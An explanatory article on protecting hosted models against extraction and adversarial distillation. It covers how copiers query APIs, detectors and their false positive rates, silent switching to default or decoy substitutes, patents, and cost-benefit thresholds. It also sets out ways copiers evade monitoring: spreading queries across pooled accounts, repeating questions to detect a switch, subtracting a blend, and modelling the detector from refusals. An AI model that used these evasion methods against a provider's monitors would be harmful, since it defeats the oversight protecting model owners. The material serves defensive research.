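# Defending deployed models against extraction by switching suspicious users to a substitute model

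## How a model is copied through its query interface

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers. Customers send inputs through a programming interface (an API), often paying per query, and receive outputs without seeing the model's parameters. But each output is an example of what the model does, and a customer who collects enough examples can use them as a training set for a copy. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute, rates the difficulty of such copying as low to moderate and its consequences as high.

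The protected model is the one whose owner wants to prevent copying. A copier is a person or organisation that queries it to train a clone, and a genuine user is someone who just wants the answers. Names for these vary across the literature. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists twelve terms for the clone alone, including "knockoff", "copycat network" and "student model". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the clone the "substitute model", which can be confusing because in the defence described below, the substitute model belongs to the owner.

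Developers routinely train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones. This legitimate method is called distillation, with the large model as "teacher" and the small one as "student". Doing it to another developer's language model without permission is now called adversarial distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to distillation by three rival laboratories.

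### The copying loop

A copier starts by choosing inputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, divides copiers into those who have data from the protected model's training set or a similar one, and those who have no suitable data. A copier without data can use a generator program to synthesise inputs and adjust them based on the protected model's answers. Queries cost money and providers cap them, so the copier has a query budget of B inputs. Zhao and colleagues write the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the copier looks for the set of at most B inputs whose answers carry the most information about the protected model.

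The copier then sends the inputs to the protected model and stores each one with its answer. Researchers call the protected model a "labelling oracle" because it provides labels that a human annotator would otherwise have to supply. Next, the copier trains the clone on the stored pairs, adjusting its parameters step by step to bring its outputs closer to the stored answers. Finally, the copier tests the clone on examples held back from training. If the clone does badly on some kind of input, the copier can send more queries of that kind and repeat the process.

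The number of queries needed to copy a model depends heavily on the inputs. Early experiments copied small image classifiers, often ones trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), the copier had the training images but not their labels. Training only on the queried images produced a clone that classified 86.5% of test images correctly after 4,000 queries. A method that also learned from the images the copier never sent reached 88.0% with 250 queries. The protected model's accuracy was 95.75%.

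Extraction costs much more when the attacker has no good images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) estimates the cost of an attack that needs no images but makes 20 million synthetic queries. Human annotators could label the whole CIFAR-10 set for about $2,400, so the attack saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. The paper concludes that people often exaggerate the practical threat. That seems right for classifiers whose labels crowd workers can supply at four cents each, but it applies poorly to language models that write out solutions to hard problems, because the answers themselves are the main expense.

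### What a clone learns from each kind of answer

Classifier interfaces differ in how much of the model's output they reveal. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels, from least to most: the most likely class only, that class with a confidence score, scores for the top few classes, scores for all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities.

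Full probabilities carry information that a single label leaves out. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but one many times larger than it assigns to "carrot". The ratio shows which classes the classifier treats as similar, and a clone can learn those similarities from it.

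Suppose a classifier has three classes, car, truck and carrot, and a copier sends it a photograph of a car. The protected model computes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The half-trained clone gives the same photograph 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Under the standard training loss, each step changes the clone's logit for each class in proportion to the target probability minus the clone's probability.

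| Class | Clone now | Target, label only | Push | Target, full probabilities | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Truck | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Carrot | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.19 |

Training on the label alone pushes the clone's logits for truck and carrot down equally. Training on the full probabilities pushes the logit for carrot down faster than the logit for truck, so one car photograph also gives the clone a little information about trucks. A copier can amplify this effect with a temperature, a number used to flatten the probabilities. At temperature 2 (take square roots, then rescale so that they sum to one), the protected model's answer becomes roughly 0.70 for car, 0.22 for truck and 0.07 for carrot, and the difference between truck and carrot has more effect on training.

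Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure how much a small network gains from learning to match a large network's softened probabilities. The small network made 146 test errors when trained in the normal way and 74 when it also had to match those probabilities. The large network made 67. They then repeated the matching with every 3 removed from the small network's training data. After they corrected one bias term, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

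Withholding the probabilities may protect a model less than those results suggest. Shafran and colleagues trained clones on the protected model's full probabilities, on its bare labels, and on the true labels from the dataset. When the copier had images of the right kind, all three clones performed almost equally well. Probabilities helped mainly when the copier had little suitable data. A copier that had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used random noise images for the rest of its queries reached 26.43% accuracy with labels and 47.24% with probabilities. With 10% of the training images, accuracy rose from 81.31% to 82.56%.

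A language model returns text, so the copier trains the clone to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) of the stored response from the query and the tokens before it. The most informative part of the response is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out that a clone can learn more from a trace than from a question and answer alone, because the trace breaks the solution into steps. The training loss covers every token of the stored response, so the clone learns to produce those steps as well as the answer.

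Providers have reacted by hiding the reasoning traces. OpenAI calls the hidden text "protected reasoning". Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the company hides traces because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Much of the recent copying aims to extract this text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the company's models for this purpose, without breaking any encryption.

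### Copying the skill or copying the answers

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a clone's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the protected model, mistakes included. Suppose the protected model mistakes a pickup truck for a car. Someone copying it to build a competing product would want the clone to answer "truck", but someone copying it to rehearse attacks needs the clone to answer "car", because attacks developed on the clone transfer better to the protected model when the two share errors.

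Training a clone to agree exactly with the original is hard. Jagielski and colleagues trained clones of a clothing classifier with the same random starting values and order of examples as the original, yet agreement reached only 93.7% on ordinary test images and 65.7% on random inputs. They did recover a small two-layer network almost exactly by solving for its weights, but this technique applies much more narrowly. Most work on defences measures clone accuracy, the share of test inputs that the clone gets right. This measure fits the commercial worry, but a defence can score well on it while the clone still reproduces enough of the original's behaviour to serve an attacker.

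### Detecting a copier

A detector scores a query, or a whole account, for signs of copying. The owner sets a threshold, and an account whose score passes it becomes a flagged user. A false positive is a genuine user or query that the detector flags, and a false negative is a copier, or a copier's query, that it fails to flag. Moving the threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other.

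One common sign of copying is the out-of-distribution query, an input unlike the data the protected model was trained to handle, such as a picture of a house number sent to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Copiers without suitable data send many of these queries. The sign is imperfect because genuine users also send odd inputs, and a copier with the right data doesn't need to send any.

Shafran and colleagues built a simple system of this kind to study copying, not to propose a defence. It returned the protected model's answer when the model's top probability exceeded a threshold, and a plausible but wrong answer otherwise. In most of their tests, they computed the top probability at temperature 2. At that temperature, the top probability for the car photograph above drops from 0.90 to about 0.70, so the car's owner would get a wrong answer if the threshold were 0.75.

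On CIFAR-10 at the ordinary temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gave a false positive rate of 2.5% and cut the service's accuracy from 95.5% to 94.5%. At a threshold of 0.99, the false positive rate was 10.6% and the accuracy 88.9%. Accuracy fell by less than the share of diverted queries because the system diverted the images on which the model was least confident, and the model would have got some of those wrong anyway. At temperature 2, the 0.99 threshold flagged 99.7% of genuine queries, which made the service nearly useless.

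A false positive rate also needs a unit, such as accounts or queries. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic puts the rate for its new safeguards below 0.1%. At 0.1% per account, a service with ten million genuine accounts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. At 0.1% per query, a person who sends 1,000 genuine queries would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

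### Switching, and four other responses

The switching defence puts a query handler between the users and the models. The handler checks each query with the detector, then sends unflagged traffic to the protected model and flagged traffic to a substitute. The substitute can be a default model, which is an ordinary working model of lower value, such as an older or smaller one. It can also be a decoy model, built to look like the protected model but give answers that are of little use for training a clone or that train it wrongly. In silent switching, the provider does not tell the user about the switch. A copier then keeps paying for answers that make a worse clone, but a genuine user flagged by mistake also keeps relying on the substitute's answers. American security agencies now include a version of silent switching in their recommendations. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning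 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that providers can route suspected operators to less capable models without notifying them.

Blocking uses the same detector but stops all answers to the account. The copier then knows they have been detected and can open another account and change tactics. The visible cutoff helps genuine users who are flagged by mistake, because they know they have been blocked and can complain. If they were silently switched to a substitute model, they might notice only that the answers had got worse.

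Rate limits cap how many queries an account can send in a given time, which slows the collection of a large training set without requiring a detector. Copiers respond by spreading requests over many accounts, and Help Net Security describes pools of premium subscriptions used for this purpose. The limits also restrict legitimate users who send many queries.

Adding noise to every answer needs no detector either, but genuine users get the noise too. For language models, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the aim as producing reasoning traces that stay useful to readers but are ineffective for training a student model. One early method, Antidistillation Sampling, shifts the choice of each token towards text that is still plausible but trains a student badly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method could produce reasoning that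 changes language midway or contains meaningless fragments, sometimes with the final answer still correct. Ma and colleagues got better results by using a second language model to rewrite each trace, which also made the answers more accurate. But their rewriter was far larger than the model it protected and corrected some of its mistakes, and a provider guarding its best model has no such rewriter available.

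Watermarking gives a model's owner evidence for a later dispute but doesn't prevent copying. The owner puts a pattern in the model's answers that a clone will learn in training, then queries a suspect model and checks for the pattern. A false positive means accusing an innocent developer. Ma and colleagues tested an older watermark, based on swapping synonyms, on models that had never trained on the watermarked answers. With five test queries, the false positive rate was between 76% and 80%. Their own method reduced it to zero in the same test.

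### Why the owner's two aims conflict

Ma and colleagues require a defence to lower the clone's accuracy by more than some large margin while lowering the accuracy of the answers users receive by no more than a small one. These conditions are hard to meet together because the clone is trained on the same answers that the service provides to customers, and correct, well-explained answers are useful for both purposes.

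Switching tries to avoid this problem by giving different users different answers, so it relies on the detector to tell copiers from genuine users. Shafran and colleagues point out that this must fail when a copier's queries all come from the distribution the model was built to serve, because genuine users send the same inputs. The owner can then spoil the copier's answers only by spoiling the service. Even against weaker copiers, the owner must choose which substitute to use. A competent default model does little harm to genuine users flagged by mistake, but it also gives the copier competent answers to train on, while a decoy that ruins the clone also gives those users ruined answers.

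## Published designs for the query handler and the substitute model

Oracle has filed for a patent on a "machine learning model attack guard". When the guard detects a possible attack, it answers from a shadow model that stands in for the real one. Press coverage presented this as a way to protect training data. Preventing someone from copying the model is a different aim and requires a different kind of substitute.

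Suppose a hospital sells access to a diagnostic model that it trained on patient records. An attacker who is after the records may only need to find out whether a particular patient is among them, which could take just a few queries. The substitute for that attacker must never have been trained on the records, but it can diagnose as well as the real model. Another attacker may want to copy the model's diagnostic skill, and the substitute for that attacker must give answers that are of little use for training a copy. An older, weaker model trained on the same records might work, although it would still expose the records to anyone looking for them.

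*Adversarial Treatment To Machine Learning Model Adversary* (Kesarwani, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2020), an IBM patent application dating from January 2019, defines stealing as learning enough to duplicate either the model or its training data. It uses the basic switching design, with a shadow model as the substitute. An owner who has no shadow model can simulate one by adding errors to the real answers.

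Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, gives more detail on how to make the substitute. Its patent claims include a second model trained partly on the answers that the suspected copier has already received, as the patent examiner recites them in *Protecting a Model Against an Adversary*, a page on Prosecution Insights, a website that tracks patent examinations.

Some designs don't use a substitute model. In *Method for Protecting a Machine Learning Model Against Extraction* (2020), a granted patent, several differently built models process every input alongside the protected one. The system combines their outputs, compares the result with the protected model's output, and returns a random output if the comparison suggests an adversarial input. In *Method for Preventing the Extraction of a Machine Learning Model*, the protected model learns to recognise a second class of inputs and returns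 a notification instead of a prediction for them.

A patent application shows that someone conceived a design, but it isn't evidence that the design works. Kesarwani and colleagues don't report training a clone on a shadow model's answers to see how good the clone would be.

A rejected application does not show that a design fails, either. In April 2026, IBM's application was in its ninth round of examination with every pending claim rejected, according to Prosecution Insights' *Adversarial Treatment to Machine Learning Model Adversary*. One objection was that the idea was obvious given an older system that reroutes suspicious emails to an automated "honeypot", which replies with questions until the sender gives up. By contrast, IBM told the examiner that switching to its shadow model keeps adversaries from knowing they have been identified. By May 2026, Ericsson's claims had also been rejected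 as obvious in their first round of examination.

### One query's path through the handler

When someone sends a photograph of a pickup truck to a vehicle classifier, the handler first logs it. *Threats through use*, from the security non-profit OWASP, recommends that a model's owner record the input, the date and time, and the user. OWASP's *Input threats* also recommends recording changes to the model and the detection mechanism, to help staff reconstruct an incident. A switching system also needs to log which model answered, because otherwise nobody could later tell which of a customer's answers came from the substitute.

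Next, the detector updates the user's score. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest several signals:

- the number of queries within a set time, with particular attention to a burst before the owner upgrades the model (a copier who hasn't finished by then has to start again on a different model)
- the resemblance between the user's profile and those of known adversaries
- the number of queries close to a decision boundary, where a small change to the input would change the model's answer.

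A photograph of a pickup truck might well lie near the model's boundary between "car" and "truck". One such photograph is not suspicious, but hundreds in an hour could be an attempt to trace the boundary. They could also come from a genuine user who classifies the easy vehicles without the model and pays only for the hard ones.

Ericsson's claims describe comparing a user's queries with other users' queries, the same user's past queries and known extraction attacks. They also include a "data extraction level", which measures how much of the feature space (the range of inputs as the model represents them) the user's queries have covered. If the owner divided this space into 1,000 regions and a user's queries had landed in 300, the coverage would be 30%. A garage that sent only photographs of vans would have low coverage however many it sent. A company testing the classifier before buying it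 might have coverage as high as someone trying to copy it.

The score is then compared with one or more thresholds. In Ericsson's claims, passing a first threshold can start training the second model, and passing a second threshold can start switching the user to it. A third model can answer the user while the second is still in training. With this staging, the owner doesn't have to build a substitute for every account that looks slightly odd, but a copier gets more time with the protected model.

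If the account is over the threshold, the handler chooses which model responds to the photograph. In IBM's amended claims, the detector intercepts the query before it reaches the deployed model, so a flagged query never uses that model. The granted patent with the random outputs can't work this way, because its detector needs the protected model's output to make the comparison. Every query, genuine or not, has to run through the protected model and all the others. With four extra models of equal size, each query would take five times as much computation as running the protected model alone.

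The handler returns the reply in the usual format. To hide a switch from the user, the substitute must also match the protected model's speed and the number of decimal places in its confidence scores. A smaller model will usually be faster, so the handler may have to delay its answers.

The IBM inventors use the last step, review, to gather evidence. They give each adversary a different shadow model. If a suspicious product later appears on the market, the owner can compare it with the shadow models, and a match would identify the account that supplied the training data. Kesarwani and colleagues write that this can "guarantee" that the product's maker could not have got the model anywhere else. That seems too strong, because models trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes anyway. The owner would need to show that the product agrees with one shadow model much more closely than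 with the rest, and the shadow models would have to differ enough to show this. If a copier pooled answers from several flagged accounts, the match would be even less clear.

The same review could look for genuine users flagged by mistake, but the IBM application includes no step for finding them or returning them to the protected model. OWASP suggests that alerts come with possible next steps, such as blocking a request, slowing a session or investigating the suspected source. Investigating before the switch would catch some of these mistaken flags, but it would be slow, and the copier would keep collecting good answers during the investigation.

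### Choices about the switch

A design can switch a single query or the whole account to the substitute model. Judging each query separately limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one genuine query in a thousand. A customer who sends 1,000 queries would get about one answer from the substitute. If a single flag switched the whole account and it came on the 500th query, the next 500 answers would come from the substitute too. But a per-query detector uses only the current query. It may catch photographs of cats sent to a classifier of dog breeds, the example that *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks With Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa, 2020) uses to explain the attack. It has little evidence of copying when a copier sends ordinary photographs of dogs. Account-level designs can still use volume, timing and coverage, and Kesarwani and colleagues allow for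 treating a group of colluding users as one adversary.

**A hard switch or a blend.** A hard switch sends the query to one model or the other. A blend mixes their probabilities, with a weight α that rises with suspicion:

answer = (1 − α) × protected model + α × substitute

Kariyappa's method, Adaptive Misinformation, is a blend of this type. Suppose that, for a photograph of a car, the protected model gives probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.09 for truck and 0.01 for carrot, and the substitute gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The blend changes as follows.

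| α | Car | Truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

When suspicion is low, a genuine user still sees "car" as the top label, but with a lower probability. The top label changes to "carrot" when α reaches about 0.60. If the interface returns labels without probabilities, the user sees no change until that point, so the blend acts as a hard switch. The blend also still contains the protected model's answer, which a copier who knew α and the substitute's probabilities could recover by subtracting the substitute's share.

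Text is harder to blend because the owner can't average two essays. The owner could mix the two models' probabilities for each next token if both models use the same set of tokens. Sending a growing share of the account's queries to the substitute would be simpler, but each reply would then come entirely from one model or the other.

A permanent switch suits IBM's evidence-gathering, because a clone will match the shadow model more closely the more of the shadow model's answers it has trained on. It is also the worst case for a genuine user, who never gets the paid service back. An owner could make the switch reversible by restoring accounts after review or by letting the suspicion score fall over time, though a patient copier could wait for the score to drop. How long the switch should last depends on how the owner weighs the harm of giving genuine users the substitute against the risk of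 giving copiers access to the real model.

The design that returns a notification lets genuine users know that they haven't received an answer, so they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. It also helps copiers, because each notification marks an input that the detector caught. A copier who collected enough of them could train a model of the detector and use it to choose safer queries. The design in the random-output patent avoids giving this signal, but it gives a nonsense answer to a user who may act on it.

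### Comparing the substitutes

The designs give the owner many options for the substitute. Ericsson's claims alone mention synthetic data, public data, non-confidential data, data of below-average quality, and training data shifted by random amounts.

| Substitute | How the owner makes it | Cost | What it leaks | What a wrongly flagged user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller model | Keeps an ordinary model in service | Low, if other customers already use it | All of its own skill | Usable answers, weaker on hard questions |
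| Model trained on public, low-value data | Trains a new model on data that anyone can get | One extra model to train and host | Little that the copier couldn't learn from the same data | Sound answers on common matters, poor ones on the specialism the user pays for |
| Model trained on synthetic data | Generates examples, then trains on them | One extra model, plus the generation | Depends on the source of the examples | Uneven answers |
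| Model trained on perturbed labels | Changes some of the labels in real training data | One extra model | Whatever survives the changes | Mostly right answers mixed with plausible errors |
| Model trained to be wrong | Rewards wrong answers in training | One extra model, which can be small | Sometimes the right answer, by elimination | Wrong answers that look like the real service |

An older or smaller model is the easiest substitute to justify to an angry customer, but it gives the copier a working product too. A clone of last year's model is worth a good deal, but only to a developer whose own model is worse. So the protection depends on how good the copier's own model is, which the owner usually doesn't know.

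For language models, Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, take the low-value approach. Their defence, called Knowledge Trap, steers extraction attacks so that copiers spend their query budget on knowledge that is of little use in later tasks. It uses a "honeypot knowledge graph", a network of linked low-value topics, and "breadcrumbs" that lead the copier from one topic to the next. The defence is designed to work without blocking queries or altering outputs, so it should harm genuine users less than a decoy that gives false answers. It seems best suited to copiers who use earlier answers to choose their next questions, because those working through a fixed list have no reason to follow the breadcrumbs.

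Synthetic data is safe if the owner generates it with simple rules or an unrelated model, because the substitute then learns nothing from the protected model. Generating it with the protected model is the convenient way to get good examples quickly, but this is unsafe because it makes the substitute a distilled copy.

Perturbed labels protect a model less than their error rate suggests. If the owner gives a random wrong label to one in five training photographs of trucks, "truck" is still by far the most common label on them, so a model trained on the set may well learn to answer "truck" every time. Random offsets to numbers have the same weakness, since offsets that are too high as often as too low tend to cancel out over many examples. Changes can mislead a clone only if they follow a pattern that training won't average away.

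A defence can also put the errors into the answer itself, without a second model. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that returns misleading but still useful class probabilities, which forces the copier to discard them and use only the labels. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, a copier with suitable images lost almost nothing by training on labels alone, so this defence should matter most against copiers with poor data.

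A substitute model trained to be wrong can reveal more than its owner intends. If it is always wrong on a two-class problem, an attacker can get every right answer by swapping the labels. With ten classes, a wrong answer rules out only one of them, but regular errors are still a problem. If the substitute labels every truck as a carrot, the attacker can check a few answers by eye, spot the rule and correct the whole dataset. This is also the worst kind of substitute for users flagged by mistake, because a good one makes errors that look reasonable, while random outputs are often absurd enough to notice.

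In *HoneypotNet*, the owner tries to poison the clone by replacing the protected model's final layer with a "honeypot layer" and training that layer in two nested loops. The inner loop trains a simulated clone on the layer's current answers, and the outer loop adjusts the layer to poison that clone while keeping the service's original performance. (The paper calls the simulated clone a "shadow model", the term IBM uses for the substitute.) The poison is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that appears only on inputs containing a particular trigger. Everyone gets the same answers, so the design needs no detector, which could make mistakes. But a backdoored clone can still work well on ordinary inputs, and that may be enough for the copier.

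Cost grows quickly when each flagged account gets its own substitute. A large company can afford to train 1,000 separate image classifiers, but not 1,000 separate language models unless they share most of their parameters, in which case they may be too similar to serve as IBM's evidence. Simulating a shadow model by adding errors to the protected model's answers avoids the training, but the owner still pays the full cost of computing each answer for the copier.

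### The same question before and after the switch

A user sends the photograph of the pickup truck on Monday and gets "truck". The detector flags the account on Tuesday, and when the user sends the same photograph on Wednesday, they get "car".

A copier can try to detect the switch by repeating a few set questions every day. If the substitute agrees with the protected model on 90% of such questions, the chance that all of 20 repeated questions keep their old answers is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the copier has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one change. A change is harder to interpret because language models often vary their wording and owners update them without warning. Whether users notice in practice needs testing. A genuine user who gets two conflicting answers from what looks like the same service may well trust the newer one, which came from the substitute.

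The simplest repair is to store the answers each user has received and return the stored answer when that user repeats a question. The handler can catch near-repeats of images with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays the same when someone slightly crops or recompresses a picture. Near-repeats of text questions are harder to catch because a user can reword a question in many ways.

Storing answers also helps with the simulated shadow model. If the handler adds a new random error each time, a copier can ask the same question repeatedly and take the most common reply. If each reply has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the most common of five replies is right at least 94% of the time. Storing the answer keeps the error fixed for each input, so repeating the question doesn't remove it.

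Ericsson's design trains the second model on the pairs of queries and answers that the suspected copier has already collected, and can add synthetic variations on them. The model should then give the same answers as before to most of those queries, and sensible answers to similar ones. If the owner trains it only on those pairs and public data, the copier pays to query what is in effect a clone it could have built itself. Unlike the other substitutes, a model trained this way can't reveal anything about the protected model that the copier doesn't already have.

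This freezes the copier's progress at the point of the switch, so its effectiveness depends on how early the switch happens. A detector that needs 4,000 queries to flag someone reliably would be far too late for a copier who needs only 250 answers, as in one of the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments. For a wrongly flagged user, the quality of the service would depend on their past queries. Someone who asks similar questions every week might hardly notice the change, but a new customer with 30 past queries would get a very poor model, as would a long-standing customer who moved to a new subject.

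### A substitute distilled from the protected model

Distillation is the obvious way to make a convincing substitute. The owner already has the protected model, and the distilled copy takes little compute to run and will match the original's style and most of its answers. It would pass the repeated-question test more often than an unrelated model would, and users flagged by mistake would still be well served.

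These advantages all come from the substitute's resemblance to the protected model, but a clone trained only on the substitute's answers can resemble the protected model too. Suppose the substitute agrees with the protected model on 95% of ordinary inputs, and the clone agrees with the substitute on 95% of the same inputs. The clone can differ from the protected model only where one of those agreements fails, which is at most 10% of the inputs, so it matches the protected model on at least 90%. If the owner weakens the substitute until it agrees with the protected model on only 70%, the guaranteed match falls to 65%, but a wrongly flagged user then gets a different answer three times in ten.

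Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, build a defence from ensembles of distilled models. They object that most existing defences assume copiers send out-of-distribution queries, which the owner can detect. Their use of distilled models suggests that distillation need not leave a model easy to copy, provided that the owner trains it to resist copying as well as to agree with its teacher, whereas ordinary distillation trains only for agreement.

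An owner might instead distil selectively, leaving the valuable subjects out of the training questions, but this doesn't reliably keep those subjects out of the student. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network on a large one's output probabilities, and it learned to recognise 3s without being shown any. A substitute that returns only labels or text would pass on less than those probabilities did.

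## What theory says about detecting copiers and switching them

A detector gives each account a score, and the owner has to decide how high the score must be before switching the account. Let p be the probability that the account is copying, given everything the owner knows about it. Let B (no longer the query budget) be the loss that the owner avoids by switching a copier, and C the loss from switching a genuine user. Switching gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays when

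pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides and dividing by B + C gives the threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If switching a copier saves $10,000 and switching a genuine user costs $100, the owner should switch any account with more than about a 1% chance of being a copier, including some that are almost 99% likely to be genuine. If switching a genuine user costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 9.1%.

C is roughly the harm per affected answer times the number of answers affected before someone corrects the mistake. Suppose a blocked customer complains, and support staff restore the account after 100 queries have gone unanswered. If each missing answer costs the customer $2, C is $200. A silently switched customer loses the difference in quality between the two models, which might be worth 10 cents an answer with a good default model. But if they send 5,000 queries without noticing, C is $500. With a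 decoy, a single wrong answer that a customer acts on could cost more than either of these totals. Owners are also likely to underestimate C for silent switching, because customers don't complain about a switch they haven't noticed.

B also depends on the substitute, because a clone still learns something from a competent default model. Suppose an owner has two substitutes with these costs and benefits.

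| Substitute | Loss avoided per copier (B) | Loss per genuine user (C) | Switching pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | $4,000 | $50 | p = 1.2% |
| Decoy | $10,000 | $1,000 | p = 9.1% |

The decoy beats the default model only when its extra benefit, $6,000 × p, exceeds its extra harm, $950 × (1 − p), which happens above p = 13.7%. So the owner should leave accounts with p below 1.2% alone, give those between 1.2% and 13.7% the default model, and give the rest the decoy. This supports staged thresholds like those in Ericsson's patent claims.

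### Why most flagged users can be genuine

The probability p depends on how rare copiers are as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine users. It flags 95 copiers and about 1,000 genuine users, so a flagged account has only an 8.7% chance of being a copier's.

Switching every flagged account is worthwhile if 95B exceeds 1,000C, so B must be more than about 10.5 times C. The default model in the table is well above this threshold, with a ratio of 80. The decoy is just below it, with a ratio of 10, even though the detector's error rates seem excellent.

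With 10,000 copiers among the million accounts, the same detector would flag 9,500 copiers and 990 genuine users, and p would be about 91%. With only ten copiers, p would be below 1%. The owner rarely knows which case applies, because they can't count the copiers who escape detection. Detectors' measured error rates, which a later section covers, aren't enough on their own to determine which case applies.

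A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes differ from the first detector's. Suppose reviewers examine the 1,095 flagged accounts, correctly confirming 90% of the copiers and wrongly confirming 5% of the genuine users. About 86 copiers and 50 genuine users remain, which raises p to 63%. The reviewers miss about ten of the copiers that the first check caught, but both substitutes are now worth using.

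A second check that uses the same evidence as the first will repeat many of its mistakes. For example, any detector that counts exam questions will flag a teacher who sends hundreds of them to test a marking scheme. If the second check confirmed half of the wrongly flagged users instead of 5%, p would reach only 15%. Payment records or a conversation with the customer would probably help more than a second score computed from the same queries.

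Repeated testing also produces more false positives. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) simulated a rule that raises an alarm the first time a weekly test crosses a 1% threshold. Within 16 weeks, the rule had raised an alarm in a quarter of the runs without any copying. If the weekly tests had been independent, it would have done so in about 15% of those runs.

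The same paper tested a conformal test martingale, a rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. It works like a series of bets against the traffic being normal, starting with a stake of 1 and using odds that would be fair if the traffic were normal. For normal traffic, the chance that the stake ever grows to 100 is at most 1%, so the detector raises the alarm only when the stake reaches 100, but copiers keep collecting answers until then.

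### Answers that leak before the flag

If each account gets n answers from the protected model before the detector flags it, a copier with k accounts collects k × n answers. For example, 50 accounts with 200 answers each yield 10,000. Switching the accounts to the substitute model afterwards doesn't remove those answers from the clone's training set.

The first answers a copier gets can be the most valuable. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a small language model scored 3.5% on a set of school mathematics problems before training. Training on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs raised the score by 7.5 points, 3,000 pairs by 10.4 and 10,000 pairs by 15.9. At 200 answers per account, five accounts would supply almost half of the gain that 50 would. The test used one student model and one benchmark, and took its answers from an existing dataset instead of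 a live protected model, so the exact figures may not carry over.

If the owner halves n, the number of answers a copier can collect from each account, the copier needs only twice as many accounts. At $20 per account, the accounts needed to collect 10,000 answers would cost $1,000 at 200 answers each and $2,000 at 100 each. Neither sum would stop a company that wants a competitive model. Flagging accounts sooner also means judging them on less evidence, which usually produces more false positives.

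Joint detection reduces the leak more. If the owner links all k accounts and flags them together after n answers in total, the copier gets n answers instead of k × n. Pooling also makes weak evidence more useful. Suppose each of a copier's accounts scores half a standard deviation above the average for genuine users, which is far too little to justify a flag. If the errors are independent, the average score of 100 such accounts is five standard errors above the genuine average.

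But the owner must choose those 100 accounts using evidence other than their scores, such as shared payment details, because the 100 highest scores among a million genuine accounts would also have a high average. If the owner links accounts wrongly, for example by mistaking a university's shared network for a copying operation, a hundred students could lose the real service at once.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) treats measures such as rate limits and activity monitoring as limits on the copier's query budget, and treats the number of distinct prompts available to the copier as a separate budget. Having more accounts helps the copier less when the prompt budget is the smaller of the two, because a copier with only 5,000 useful questions gains little from being able to ask 50,000.

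Learning theory can turn the leak into a formal limit. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control over use, includes a theorem on the number of authorised answers N that an owner can give before extraction becomes possible:

N < c × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here, d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error allowed in the clone, δ is the probability of failure allowed, and c is a constant. For a copier with many accounts, N is the total across accounts, k × n. To resist extraction, an owner must stay under the cap, but that doesn't guarantee safety. A large neural network can have an enormous d, so the cap may allow far more answers than a copier needs for a useful clone.

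In *QUEEN* (2024), the defender tries to control how many sensitive queries it answers honestly. The altered answers aim to reverse the clone's training, using this formula:

altered answer = 2 × clone's current answer − protected model's answer

In the earlier example, the protected model gave a photograph of a car probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.09 for truck and 0.01 for carrot, while the half-trained clone gave 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The altered answer is 0.30, 0.31 and 0.39. Training on it pushes the clone's logits by −0.30, +0.11 and +0.19, exactly the opposite of the pushes from the honest answer. To construct the altered answer, the owner has to estimate what the clone currently predicts. A genuine user who received it would see "carrot" as the most likely label, so C would be high.

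### A theoretical limit on detectors that watch queries

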